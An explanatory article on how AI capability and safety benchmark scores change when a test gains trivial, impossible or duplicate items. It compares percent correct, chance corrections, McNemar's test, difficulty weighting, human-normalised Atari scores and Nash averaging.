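# How AI capability and safety scores react when a test gains trivial or duplicate items

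## Items, scores and what it means for a score to be invariant

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations have many parts, called items, such as exam questions, programming problems, harmful requests that the system should refuse, or games against an opponent. The items a tester uses to compute a score form the item pool, and a published pool with a fixed scoring method is a benchmark. Developers, customers and regulators mostly read the score, a single number that summarizes hundreds or thousands of results. That number depends on the pool as well as on the system. If a tester adds a thousand questions that every system already answers correctly, no system becomes more capable, but some scores rise, others stay the same, and a verdict that depends on a fixed cut-off can change.

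### The table behind every score

The raw output of any test fits in a table with one row per system, one column per item and a result in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, calls this table the response matrix. The lab's matrix for SWE-bench Verified, where software agents try to fix real bugs from open-source projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Its matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across 14 subjects, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. A cell usually holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail, and sometimes a fraction, such as the share of ten attempts that succeeded. Red teaming, which means attacking a model to provoke harmful output, produces the same kind of table, with models as rows, attack prompts as columns, and "safe" or "unsafe" in the cells. When people compare two answers and vote for the better one, the cell instead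 records a verdict on a pair of systems.

In real tables of agent test results, a row often stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors, so the score belongs to the combination. Some cells are also empty. Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of LiveCodeBench, a programming test that keeps adding new contest problems, has 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells hold a result because older models were tested on earlier pools of 713 or 880 problems. Two averages can therefore come from different pools, and the lab warns that ability estimates from different periods are not directly comparable without a statistical adjustment to a common scale.

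Padding a pool means adding columns to the table that bring little or nothing new. A trivial item is a column of all 1s, meaning that every compared system gets the best possible result. In a safety test, this is a prompt on which none of them misbehaves. An impossible item is a column of all 0s, meaning that every compared system fails it. A redundant item is a copy or close variant of an existing column, and an exact copy is a clone.

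### Items that separate nobody

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) reports results for twelve models on a 406-question test of Indian financial regulation. All twelve passed 143 items and all twelve failed 5, so 148 items, or 36.5% of the pool, are trivial in this strict sense and separate no pair of models. An item that k of the twelve models pass separates k(12 − k) of the 66 possible pairs. This count is zero when k is 0 or 12 and peaks at 36 when k is 6.

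The formula also shows why near-trivial items, which almost every system passes with occasional slips, need their own name. An earlier draft of Pall's analysis treated items that eleven of the twelve models passed as uninformative, like items that all twelve passed. Pall corrected this because an item with a single failure still separates the model that failed from the other eleven. An item is discordant for a pair of systems if one passes it and the other fails, and only discordant items provide evidence about which of the two is better. The average item in Pall's pool is discordant for 22.9% of the pairs, so two of these models picked at random disagree, on average, on about 93 of the 406 questions.

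All these labels depend on which systems are in the table. If a weak thirteenth model were added, some of the 143 trivial items would stop being trivial. Researchers also use different thresholds. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts an item as saturated when the three strongest reference models answer it correctly on the first attempt, then repeats its analysis with stricter definitions, up to one that requires every model to succeed. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, used an average accuracy above 90% across twelve models, with eight attempts per model. The looser definitions include near-trivial items. That is reasonable for cleaning up a benchmark, but exact statements about what padding can and cannot change hold only for the strict definition, because mistakes on near-trivial items can favour one system over another.

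Redundancy differs from triviality and has at least two meanings. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines one by text (two items have similar wording) and another by behaviour (two items produce similar rankings of the models). Items can be redundant in one sense but not the other. A chemistry question and a history question may have identical columns, and a small change of wording may turn an easy question into a hard one. A clone is redundant by text and nearly so by behaviour, because a model that answers with some randomness can pass the original and fail the copy. A copy of a trivial item is also trivial, but a copy of a discordant item is not, because it counts the same success twice for the same system.

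### How padding gets in without anyone intending it

Items can become trivial over time as models improve. A question that only some models could answer one year may be easy for all of them the next, and a test is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum. Yuan and colleagues merged 18 benchmarks for models that read images, with a total of 23,250 items, and found that 49.7% of the items were above their 90% threshold. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports strong compression of scores among the top models across 60 text benchmarks. It also reports less compression on benchmarks with more items, but this correlation between existing benchmarks does not show that adding just any item to a test would help, and adding trivial ones would not.

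Testers sometimes keep using a pool after this point. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of whether a model produces toxic text. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but safety researchers continued to use it beyond 2024.

Items can also be too easy from the start. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (reasoning about negation) and DROP (reasoning about quantities). Most of the generated questions followed the rules given to the original human writers, and in a user study, researchers in the field tended to prefer the model's edits to the human ones. But models found the generated versions easier than the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues suspect that simplicity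 explains both results, because simple edits follow the guidelines more easily and are also easier to answer. If so, checking items only for validity will let a pool become more trivial over time.

Impossible items often come from mistakes in the test. In bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, the instructions tell the model to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items have a two-word route as their official answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that 47 models scored zero on all 52. A model that ignored the instruction could in principle pass, so for some comparisons these items would measure whether a model disobeys the instruction. In the pool of Yuan and colleagues, all twelve models failed the same 695 items, but human checks confirmed a defect in only 27.8% of them. Many of the rest may simply be hard, in which case they will become ordinary and eventually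 trivial as models improve.

People produce redundant test items as much as machines do. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, contains 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to badly aligned incentives for the question writers. This seems likely, because a writer who finds one productive source can quickly get many questions from it. Open submission also produces duplicates. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt and vote between the answers of two anonymous models, people keep asking the same things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and found that removing exact and near duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. The data that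 the Arena publishes is already de-duplicated, so outsiders would not have seen this repetition.

Merging benchmarks can also create duplicates. Large general-purpose benchmarks often absorb earlier ones, as Jiang and colleagues note, so the same question can be included twice from different sources. For this reason, according to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), BenchHub, a tool for assembling custom tests from existing benchmarks, offers users a de-duplicated pool.

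Safety tests have this problem too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) quotes a practitioner who had reused BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful prompts with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, and found that most of its sentences reworked the same action. Another practitioner described AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, similarly. These are individual users' impressions and give no duplication rate. If they are right, a refusal rate on such a set partly counts one learned refusal many times.

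### Value, gap, order and decision

There are three kinds of score. An absolute score, such as percent correct, depends only on one system's results. A baseline-relative score compares a system with a fixed reference, such as random guessing, a group of humans or a named model. A peer-relative score, such as an Elo rating or a win rate, also depends on the results of the other systems in the comparison.

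A score is invariant under a change to the pool of items if it stays the same when the change is made. "The same" can refer to four things, which are often confused: the value of each system's score, the gap between two systems' scores, the order of the systems, or the decision someone makes by comparing a score with a threshold. If every system's score keeps its value, the gaps and the order stay the same too, as does the decision if the threshold is fixed. But all the values can change while the order stays the same, and such a change can still move a system across the threshold, so whether a model is classed as dangerous can depend on the choice of items.

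Yuan and colleagues measured a case in which scores changed much more than the ranking. They removed 69% of their item pool, starting with items that models could answer without seeing the image, then saturated items, then defective ones. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but the rank correlation between the full pool and the reduced one was 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is good evidence that a rough ranking can survive heavy pruning, but weaker evidence that any particular pair of models keeps its order. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down a list of 27 models still gives a rank correlation of 0.992. The result also does not isolate the effect of trivial items, since the filters removed several kinds at once.

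Haas and colleagues removed duplicates from SimpleQA, and the score changed much less than on the image benchmarks. They first dropped questions that shared a source document and then questions with similar meaning or wording, which cut the test from 4,326 items to 2,664. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 55.1% to 54.4%. The drop may be due to removing duplicates or to how they chose which question in a group to keep, since they favoured ones that three other models had all answered wrongly. A smaller change than on the image benchmarks is still what one would expect, because removing copies of items of middling difficulty usually changes an average less than removing items that are much easier than the rest.

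Invariance is not desirable at every level for every purpose. If a pool fairly samples what customers ask, and most of what they ask is easy, the trivial items belong in the value, because the value estimates how often the system will succeed in use. Those items still don't help decide which of two systems is better. Pall makes the related point that covering a domain and telling systems apart are separate aims when building a test. Including copies is harder to justify unless the repetition reflects real demand. The scoring method Nash averaging is insensitive to copies by design.

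### Two models and a hundred items

A small example lets us compare how different scores react. Models A and B take a test of 100 items. Both pass 50 of them, A alone passes another 30, B alone passes another 10, and neither passes the last 10. The tester then adds 100 trivial items, which both models pass.

| Result | Original pool | Padded pool |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 50 | 150 |
| Only A passes | 30 | 30 |
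| Only B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Neither passes | 10 | 10 |
| All items | 100 | 200 |

Both pools have 40 discordant items, and A wins 30 of them in each. The new columns contain no evidence about which model is better, so any change in a comparison between A and B comes from how the score handles items on which they agree.

The padding that makes a system look better depends on what the test is for. Adding items that every system passes raises a capability score. A refusal score is the share of harmful requests that a system declines, and it rises when the test gains requests so blatant that every system declines them, or rewordings of a request that the system already declines. In a test meant to rule out danger, a low score is reassuring, so a developer benefits from adding tasks that no system can do.

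## MMLU and its successors: percent correct and corrections for a baseline

Percent correct is the simplest absolute score, and for several years the best-known one in AI was accuracy on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and four options per question. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in March 2023. More than a year later, the strongest new models still scored between 86% and 87%, as Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *MMLU-Pro*. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, reports that current models score above 90%. On an exam like this, most questions no longer separate the leading models. Testers can respond by changing the pool of questions or how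 the score is calculated, and the algebra of averages shows what each change can achieve.

### What padding does to an average

Suppose a system has accuracy a on n items and the tester adds m trivial items. The system had na correct answers and now has na + m, so its accuracy becomes

a′ = (na + m) / (n + m).

Adding m trivial items leaves the system's n(1 − a) errors unchanged but spreads them over n + m items, so its error rate is multiplied by n/(n + m). This factor is the same for every system, so the ranking can't change and the gap between any two systems shrinks in the same proportion. In the example of models A and B, adding 100 trivial items to the original 100 raises A from 80% to 90% and B from 60% to 80%, which reduces A's lead from 20 points to 10.

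Thresholds give much less protection. If nobody controls the pool, a tester can get a system past any threshold below 100% by adding trivial items. Raising accuracy from a to a threshold t takes m = n(t − a)/(1 − t) of them. Model B needs 60 to reach 75%, 300 to reach 90% and 3,900 to reach 99%.

Adding m impossible items leaves the number of correct answers unchanged, so accuracy becomes na/(n + m). A hundred of them would lower A to 40% and B to 30%. The gap again shrinks to 10 points, so a narrow gap alone doesn't show whether a test has become too easy or contains many items that nobody can pass.

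### Ratios and baselines

Comparing the ratio of two models' error rates avoids the shrinking gap that trivial items cause. Model A makes 20 errors and B makes 40, and after the trivial padding A's error rate is still half of B's, at 10% against 20%. Impossible items do change this ratio, because they add the same number of errors to both models. With 100 of them, the error rates are 60% and 70%, and the ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.86. The ratio of accuracies shows the opposite pattern, staying at 1.33 with impossible items and falling to 1.13 with trivial ones.

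This matters for MMLU because some of its official answers are wrong. Wolfe, in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*, describes an audit called MMLU-Redux, in which reviewers checked 100 questions per subject and estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. If two models both fail 6.5% of the questions because the answer key is wrong, and have error rates of 2% and 4% on the rest, their total error rates are about 8.4% and 10.2%, a ratio of 0.82 instead of 0.50. When models score near the top of a test, a few bad items can hide most of the relative difference between their error rates.

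Removing strictly impossible items preserves the order of the models, but removing questions with real defects can change it. The audit flagged 57% of MMLU's virology questions, and Llama-3.1-405B moved from 16th to first place when the auditors counted only the questions without errors. Some models must have been getting credit for matching a wrong key or for picking the expected option on a flawed question.

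A more common adjustment for multiple-choice tests is the correction for chance. It assumes that a system knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success probability g. Its accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)g, and solving for k gives

k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

With four options, g is 0.25. Padding the pool raises Model A's corrected score from 0.73 to 0.87 and Model B's from 0.47 to 0.73, which was A's score before padding. The correction doesn't help because both models get all the added items right, while random guessing would get only a quarter of them right, so the formula counts most of the padding as knowledge.

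Using a weak model as the baseline would help. Suppose it scores 25% on the original items and also passes the 100 trivial ones. Its accuracy on the padded pool is 62.5%, and A's relative score is (90 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5) = 0.73, the same as before the trivial items were added. In general, subtracting a baseline cancels the effect of trivial items only if the baseline system passes them too and the tester measures it again on the new pool.

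BIG-bench, a collection of 204 language tasks, uses a related correction. Wolfe explains that the benchmark rescales each task's results between a low and a high reference score before averaging across tasks, which puts tasks with different metrics on a common scale. But a new task on which every model reaches the high reference still adds a maximum score to each model's average.

Standardising across models removes the effect of trivial items. The tester subtracts the mean accuracy of all models from each model's accuracy and divides by the standard deviation. Adding m trivial items to a test of n items multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by n/(n + m), so the standardised scores don't change. Adding impossible items doesn't change them either. However, each model's score now depends on which other models are included. If three models score 80%, 60% and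 40%, the middle one has a standardised score of 0. Adding a fourth model that scores 0% raises that to 0.51, even though the middle model's answers are the same.

Standardising also exaggerates small differences near saturation. Models with 98.4%, 98.2% and 98.0% get the same standardised scores as models with 80%, 60% and 40%. If the small differences come from occasional errors on near-trivial items, an average over several standardised benchmarks gives that noise as much weight as a real difference elsewhere.

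### Counting only the disagreements

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes/no results, compares two systems using only the items on which they disagree. Let b be the number of items that only A passes and c the number that only B passes. If the two systems were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to favor A or B, and the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) would usually be below 4. In the example, b is 30 and c is 10, so the statistic is 10. Equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. Trivial and impossible items do not enter the formula, so the result is the same for both pools.

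An ordinary comparison of two percentages lacks this property because it wrongly treats the results as two independent samples. A leads by 3.2 standard errors in the original pool, but by only 2.8 with 100 trivial items added. The lead approaches 2.6 as more trivial items are added, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

McNemar's test overstates the evidence when the pool contains duplicate items. If the tester duplicates the whole pool and both models repeat their answers, b becomes 60, c becomes 20 and the statistic doubles to 20, while the accuracies stay at 80% and 60%. The test assumes that each discordant item is a separate observation, so the copies make the evidence look much stronger without adding any information. A tester who knows which items are copies should count each group once.

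### Copies and subjects

Uneven copying is worse than trivial padding because it can reverse the ranking of two systems. An item that appears k times counts k times in the average. Suppose the tester adds three copies of each of the ten items that only B passes. The pool grows to 130 items, A still has 80 correct answers and B has 90, so B leads by 69.2% to 61.5%. Whenever the weaker system passes even one item that the stronger one fails, enough copies of that item will put the weaker system first. A tester who can choose which items to copy can therefore choose the winner, as researchers can by selecting datasets that favour their method.

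| Score | Original 100 items | 100 trivial items added | 100 impossible items added | 30 copies of B-only items added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A and B | 80%, 60% | 90%, 80% | 40%, 30% | 61.5%, 69.2% |
| A's lead in points | 20 | 10 | 10 | −7.7 |
| Errors of A divided by errors of B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.25 |
| Accuracy of A divided by accuracy of B | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| A and B corrected for 25% chance | 0.73, 0.47 | 0.87, 0.73 | 0.20, 0.07 | 0.49, 0.59 |
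| McNemar's statistic | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.4, with B ahead |

Averaging by subject limits some of the effect of trivial or duplicate items. The tester computes an accuracy for each subject and then averages those accuracies, so a subject with 1,000 questions counts as much as one with 100. Averaging over all questions often gives a similar number. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people each answered the same 300 questions. Their accuracy was 85.27% averaged over all 1,500 answers and 84.82% averaged over the eight categories.

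When a model's score is the average of 57 equally weighted subjects, padding or copying items inside one subject can move it by at most 1/57, or about 1.8 points. When the score is an average over items, adding enough trivial items can push it arbitrarily close to 100%. With equally weighted subjects, creating a new subject is much more effective than padding an existing one, because a new subject with a handful of trivial questions counts as much as any other.

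Trivial items can also reverse the order of two models when scores are averaged by subject, which cannot happen when they are averaged over all items. The original example could be split into two subjects of 50 items. In the first, A passes 45 and B passes 20. In the second, A passes 35 and B passes 40. The subject averages are 80% and 60%, as before. If the tester adds 250 trivial items to the first subject, A's lead there shrinks from 50 points to 8.3, while B's lead in the second stays at 10. B then has the higher subject average, 85.0% to 84.2%, although A is still ahead over all 350 items, 94.3% to 88.6%.

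### What happened when testers pruned MMLU

MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, was the first large attempt to remove easy questions from MMLU. Wang and colleagues ran eight small models, such as Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They then added harder questions from other sources, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and had experts check the answers. The final test has 12,032 questions. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by about 1 point on MMLU and by about 9 points on MMLU-Pro (72.6% to 63.7%).

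Removing easy questions can't explain most of that change. Taking 5,886 trivial items out of 14,042 would have widened a 1-point lead to only 1.7 points. It would not have changed the ratio of the two models' error rates, which fell from about 0.93 to 0.75. The new questions and options, or the corrected answers, must therefore have separated the two models in ways that the old items did not. The extra options also make a guess less likely to be right, but this accounts for little of the fall in scores. GPT-4o's chance-corrected score drops from about 83% on MMLU to 69% on MMLU-Pro, nearly as much as its raw accuracy, which drops from 87.4% to 72.6%.

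*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) offers a cleaner test of the algebra because it only removed items. The SMART method deletes a question as easy if seven leading open models all answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence. It also deletes questions that all the models can answer confidently from the options alone, which suggests that the models saw those questions in training, and it removes a random half of each cluster of similarly worded questions. On MMLU, 35.0% of the questions counted as easy and only 3.3% as similar. These filters, together with a first pass that removed exact duplicates and one unusual subset, cut the test to 8,000 questions.

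The scores of the two best models fell, Qwen2-72B's from 84.1% to 74.3% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82.3% to 71.4%. The gap between them grew from 1.8 to 2.9 points, while the ratio of their error rates stayed at 0.90. The formula predicts this when the removed questions are trivial or nearly so for both models. Qwen2-72B had failed only about 3% of the removed questions, calculated from the published percentages.

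The formula fails for weaker models because the removed questions were not all trivial for them. Gemma-7B had failed about 31% of those questions. On ARC, a science exam that the same filters cut from 3,530 questions to 1,097, Gemma-7B scored below Qwen-7B-Chat on the full test (73.8% to 76.4%) but above it on the reduced one (53.1% to 51.8%). The order of the strongest models barely changed, but a filter built from strong models' results can change the order of weaker ones.

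### Weighting items by difficulty

Instead of deleting easy items, a tester can give them less weight. Item response models do this by estimating the difficulty of each item statistically. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, proposed a simpler method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, that works directly on the table of passes and failures. It repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

- Each model collects credit from every question it solves. The credit is the question's current difficulty divided by the number of models that solved it.
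- Each question collects difficulty from every model that fails it. The amount is the model's current competency score divided by the number of questions that model failed.

A small constant in each round guarantees that the process converges. Before it starts, the method drops all questions that every model solves or every model fails. These were about 2% of the 35,550 questions in a trial with 30 models and six benchmarks. Strictly trivial and impossible items therefore have no effect on an EIP score. Duplicates still affect the score, because each model spreads its competency evenly over the questions it failed, and a question that appears twice receives two shares.

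EIP ranks models much as accuracy does. Zhang and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.85 in their main text and 0.88 in an appendix, and no model moved by more than four places. One of the changes is hard to accept, though. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20.2% accuracy, ranks above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, with 30.5%, because it answered 5.5% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 2.4%. More than 60% of the pool is multiple-choice, and random guessing gets 10% to 25% of those questions right. Guessing alone could therefore produce a 5.5% success rate, and EIP rewards lucky guesses most on the hardest questions because it gives the most credit for them.

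Zhang and colleagues' other evidence is mixed. In a simulation, two models each pass 85 of 100 questions, and EIP ranks the one with five hard and ten medium successes above the one with four hard and eleven medium. Zhang and colleagues had defined that order as the true one, so the simulation only confirms that EIP gives more weight to hard questions. A comparison with human judgment is more persuasive. Twenty volunteers judged which question was harder in each of 70 pairs, and EIP matched the consensus in 90% of the pairs, against 62.9% for a simple count of how many models failed.

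There is also an economic argument for unequal weights. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat a benchmark as an incentive: a designer picks item weights, and a developer then spends effort where it raises the score. For a single item, the best weight in their model is

v = xw / (x + rs),

where w is the social value of better performance, x measures how cheaply effort improves it, s is the noise in the result and r is the developer's aversion to risk. On a trivial item effort can't improve anything, so x is 0 and so is the weight. Plain averaging gives the item full weight regardless. The formula is about steering new effort, however. If an item has no weight, the score doesn't penalise a developer whose next model gets worse at it.

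### Redundancy across whole benchmarks

The same questions arise when testers combine many benchmarks into a suite. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, each with two scaffolds, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks for AI agents. Across these 16 configurations, the average score was above 90% on 22.0% of the tasks and below 10% on 14.6%. The advantage of the three strongest models over the other five was small at both extremes and largest on tasks of medium difficulty, as the count of separated pairs would suggest.

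Much of the suite was redundant, judging by the scores. Shi and colleagues selected benchmarks one at a time, and once they had 12, each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. Within a benchmark, three representative tasks reproduced the ranking of the configurations with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation ranged from 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks are alike, to 0.75 for CyberGym, a more varied test of finding software vulnerabilities.

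These numbers probably overstate how much a tester could discard. The eight models ranged from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any sensible task would rank such different models similarly. Separating two close competitors takes many more items. A correlation of 0.7 also leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained. The finding is more useful for deciding how to weight benchmarks. If ten benchmarks in a suite rank models in nearly the same way, an equal average counts one ability ten times, much as cloned items count one question several times within a test.

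Shi and colleagues then built Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks from 29 of the benchmarks. They started with the 1,311 tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of their attempts, and both AI and human reviewers checked the candidates. About a third of the hardest candidates that reached human review were broken. In four tasks from the GAIA2 benchmark, the checking program waited for events that the adapted version never triggered, so every agent ran out of time. A programming task required exact text strings that were missing from the instructions. Filtering for difficulty removes trivial items but also raises the share of impossible ones. Without the later checks, these would have hidden real differences between agents, because every agent fails an impossible task. On the final 82 tasks, the best configuration, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, passed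 28.0%.

### The case for keeping easy items

Easy tests can still be useful. StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks, is easy for current models, but it was among the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues found independently informative. Easy items can also show that a new model has lost an old ability, so the SMART method keeps a random 10% of the questions it classifies as easy.

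The strongest recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, which would normally count as saturation. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text.

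This is a good argument for near-trivial items but not for strictly trivial ones. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so no starting prompt was trivial for that panel. But a tester can't distinguish the two kinds of item from a single run. If five models each answer a question correctly 97% of the time, and their slips are independent, all five will pass it in 86% of single runs. A tester who deletes every question that all five models passed will usually delete this one too, and lose the evidence that each model fails it about once in 33 attempts.

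Giving credit for a family of variants only if the model passes all of them also changes the effect of adding copies. In a plain average, extra variants of a question that a model can answer raise its score. Under the stricter rule, a variant that the model always passes changes nothing, and an exact copy can lower the score, by giving the model another chance to slip, but can't raise it. An impossible variant would make every model fail the whole family, so a faulty item would lower scores more than it does in a plain average. Adding whole families that every model passes still raises the average.

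Whether an item is trivial therefore depends on the rule for success as well as on the models. If one success in four tries is enough, the five best models pass 100% of the families in Humanity's First Exam, so the test can't separate them. Under the strict rule, the same models fail about one family in seven.

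## Atari games: human-relative scores and Nash averaging

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games used to test reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from the points they score. The games are scored in points rather than percent correct, and the scales differ widely. A perfect result in Pong is 21 points, while agents often finish Skiing below −10,000. Before averaging over games, researchers have to put the results on a common scale, usually with human play as the reference. Many claims that agents are "superhuman" at Atari are based on these baseline-relative scores.

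### Scaling scores to human play

Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, explained the scale when DeepMind presented DQN, an agent that learned 49 games from the pixels on the screen. Random play counts as 0% and a professional games tester as 100%:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random).

DQN scored above 75% of the human level in more than half of the games. Unlike accuracy on an exam question, this score has no upper limit, so a single game can dominate an average. The per-game table in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists an agent that scored 1.0% in Asteroids and 4,520.1% in Asterix. In a mean over 57 games, the Asterix score alone contributes 79 points, so an agent with that score could play the other 56 games at random and still average 79% of the human level.

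A high percentage can also come from a small denominator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that an improved version of DQN raised the score in Double Dunk from 17% to 397%. The human tester scored only slightly better than random play there, so a few extra points added hundreds of percentage points.

The choice of average matters too. On the same 49 games, DQN was superhuman by its mean score of 241.1% but slightly subhuman by its median of 93.5%. When the testers started each game from positions taken from a human expert's play and allowed longer games, the mean fell to 122.0% and the median to 47.5%. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the collection, had already warned about means, citing a method that looked far better than its rivals entirely because of one game, Zaxxon.

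The median resists such outliers, but padding the test can still change it. An agent that beats the human on 24 of 49 games has a median below 100%. Adding two games that it wins raises the median above 100%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) popularised two alternatives. One of them, the interquartile mean, averages only the middle half of the results, and *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it with human-normalised scores. Suppose an agent has one result for each of 40 games. The middle half runs from the 11th-lowest result to the 30th-lowest. If a tester adds eight games with very high scores, it runs from the 13th to the 36th. The new games raise the average without entering it, because they change which of the old games count.

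The other alternative, the optimality gap, is an agent's average shortfall from the human level, ignoring any points above that level. Adding games on which every agent beats the human shrinks the gap by the same factor for all agents, just as adding questions that everyone answers correctly shrinks exam error rates.

### Which games make an agent superhuman

Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much average scores depend on the choice of games. They studied Atari100k, a test of 26 games in which an agent gets about two hours of play to learn each game. For each game, they averaged the scores of four well-known agents. The mean of these averages is 110% of the human level, but it falls to 70% without Boxing (635%) and Krull (533%), so the agents as a group no longer look superhuman.

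Lim and colleagues then divided the games into the 13 on which those four agents had done best and the 13 on which they had done worst. DIAMOND, which had the highest overall mean at 146%, did worse on the second group than every other agent they compared. Its mean on the first group was 21 times its mean on the second. Sorting games by agents' results makes some gap inevitable, but the size of this one is still informative because DIAMOND was not one of the four agents used for the sorting.

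Their remedy is the harmonic mean of the two group averages, which stays close to the lower one. For the four agents combined, the group averages are 201% and 19%, and the harmonic mean is 34%. This limits the influence of a few games with very high scores, but duplicate games still affect their group's average, and someone has to decide which group each game belongs in.

The human reference is also open to question. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) collected human world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200%. With the records set at 100% instead, Rainbow had a median of 4.2% and beat the record in two games.

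They also found that time limits can make a game trivial. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly six times as high after 30 minutes as after 5. Strong agents all play until the limit and get almost the same score, so the game no longer separates them. It can still add a large number to each agent's mean score.

The standard Atari test in effect already contains redundant, near-trivial and near-impossible games. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) used published results from 62 algorithms and found that five games could predict an algorithm's median score over 57 games to within about 10%. Some games had almost no predictive value on their own. Aitchison and colleagues think this is because, in Pong, Surround and Tennis, most algorithms easily reach a low maximum score. Many algorithms did no better than random play in the games that require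 long exploration before the first reward.

### Three properties of a better score

DeepMind researchers proposed a way to score agents on such an uneven collection. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, wanted testers to be able to include every available game without having to prune the list by hand. They asked for a score with three properties:

- **Invariance:** adding redundant copies of an agent or a game makes no difference.
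- **Continuity:** small changes in the data don't have large effects.
- **Interpretability:** the results agree with intuition in simple cases. Balduzzi and colleagues admit that this is hard to define formally.

Plain averages lack the first property, as the earlier example of copied items showed. Even an inexact copy can reverse a ranking. In one of the paper's examples, agents A, B and C average 86, 85 and 84 points over three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task, which is C's best and A's worst, changes the averages to 83.75, 84.75 and 87.5.

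### How Nash averaging works

Their method, Nash averaging, replaces equal weights with weights from an imaginary contest. For agents that play a set of games, it works as follows:

1. The tester puts all scores on a common scale and arranges them in a table, with agents as rows and games as columns.
2. One player assigns a probability to each agent, and an opponent assigns a probability to each game. The first player's payoff is the expected score, and the opponent loses the same amount. The first player therefore looks for strong agents and the second for games on which those agents do badly.
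3. The tester computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone.
4. If there are several equilibria, the tester takes the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. There is always exactly one.
5. Each agent's score is its average over the games, weighted by the second player's probabilities.

Agent i's Nash average is the sum of q(j) × S(i, j) over all games, where S(i, j) is the agent's score on game j and q(j) is the equilibrium probability of that game. In the original formulation, each player picks both agents and games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proved that the simpler contest described here gives the same result.

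The method also works when agents play each other, with the opponents acting as the items. Both players in the contest pick agents, and the table holds the logarithm of the odds that one agent beats another. In a rock-paper-scissors example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log-odds of 4.6, or about a 99% chance of winning. All three agents have a uniform average of zero.

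Now the tester adds an exact copy of C. A loses to both copies, so its uniform average falls to −1.15. B beats both, so its average rises to 1.15 and it appears to be the best agent, even though no agent plays differently. Nash averaging originally gives each agent a weight of one third. After the copying, it splits C's weight between the two versions, one sixth each, and every agent's Nash average stays at zero.

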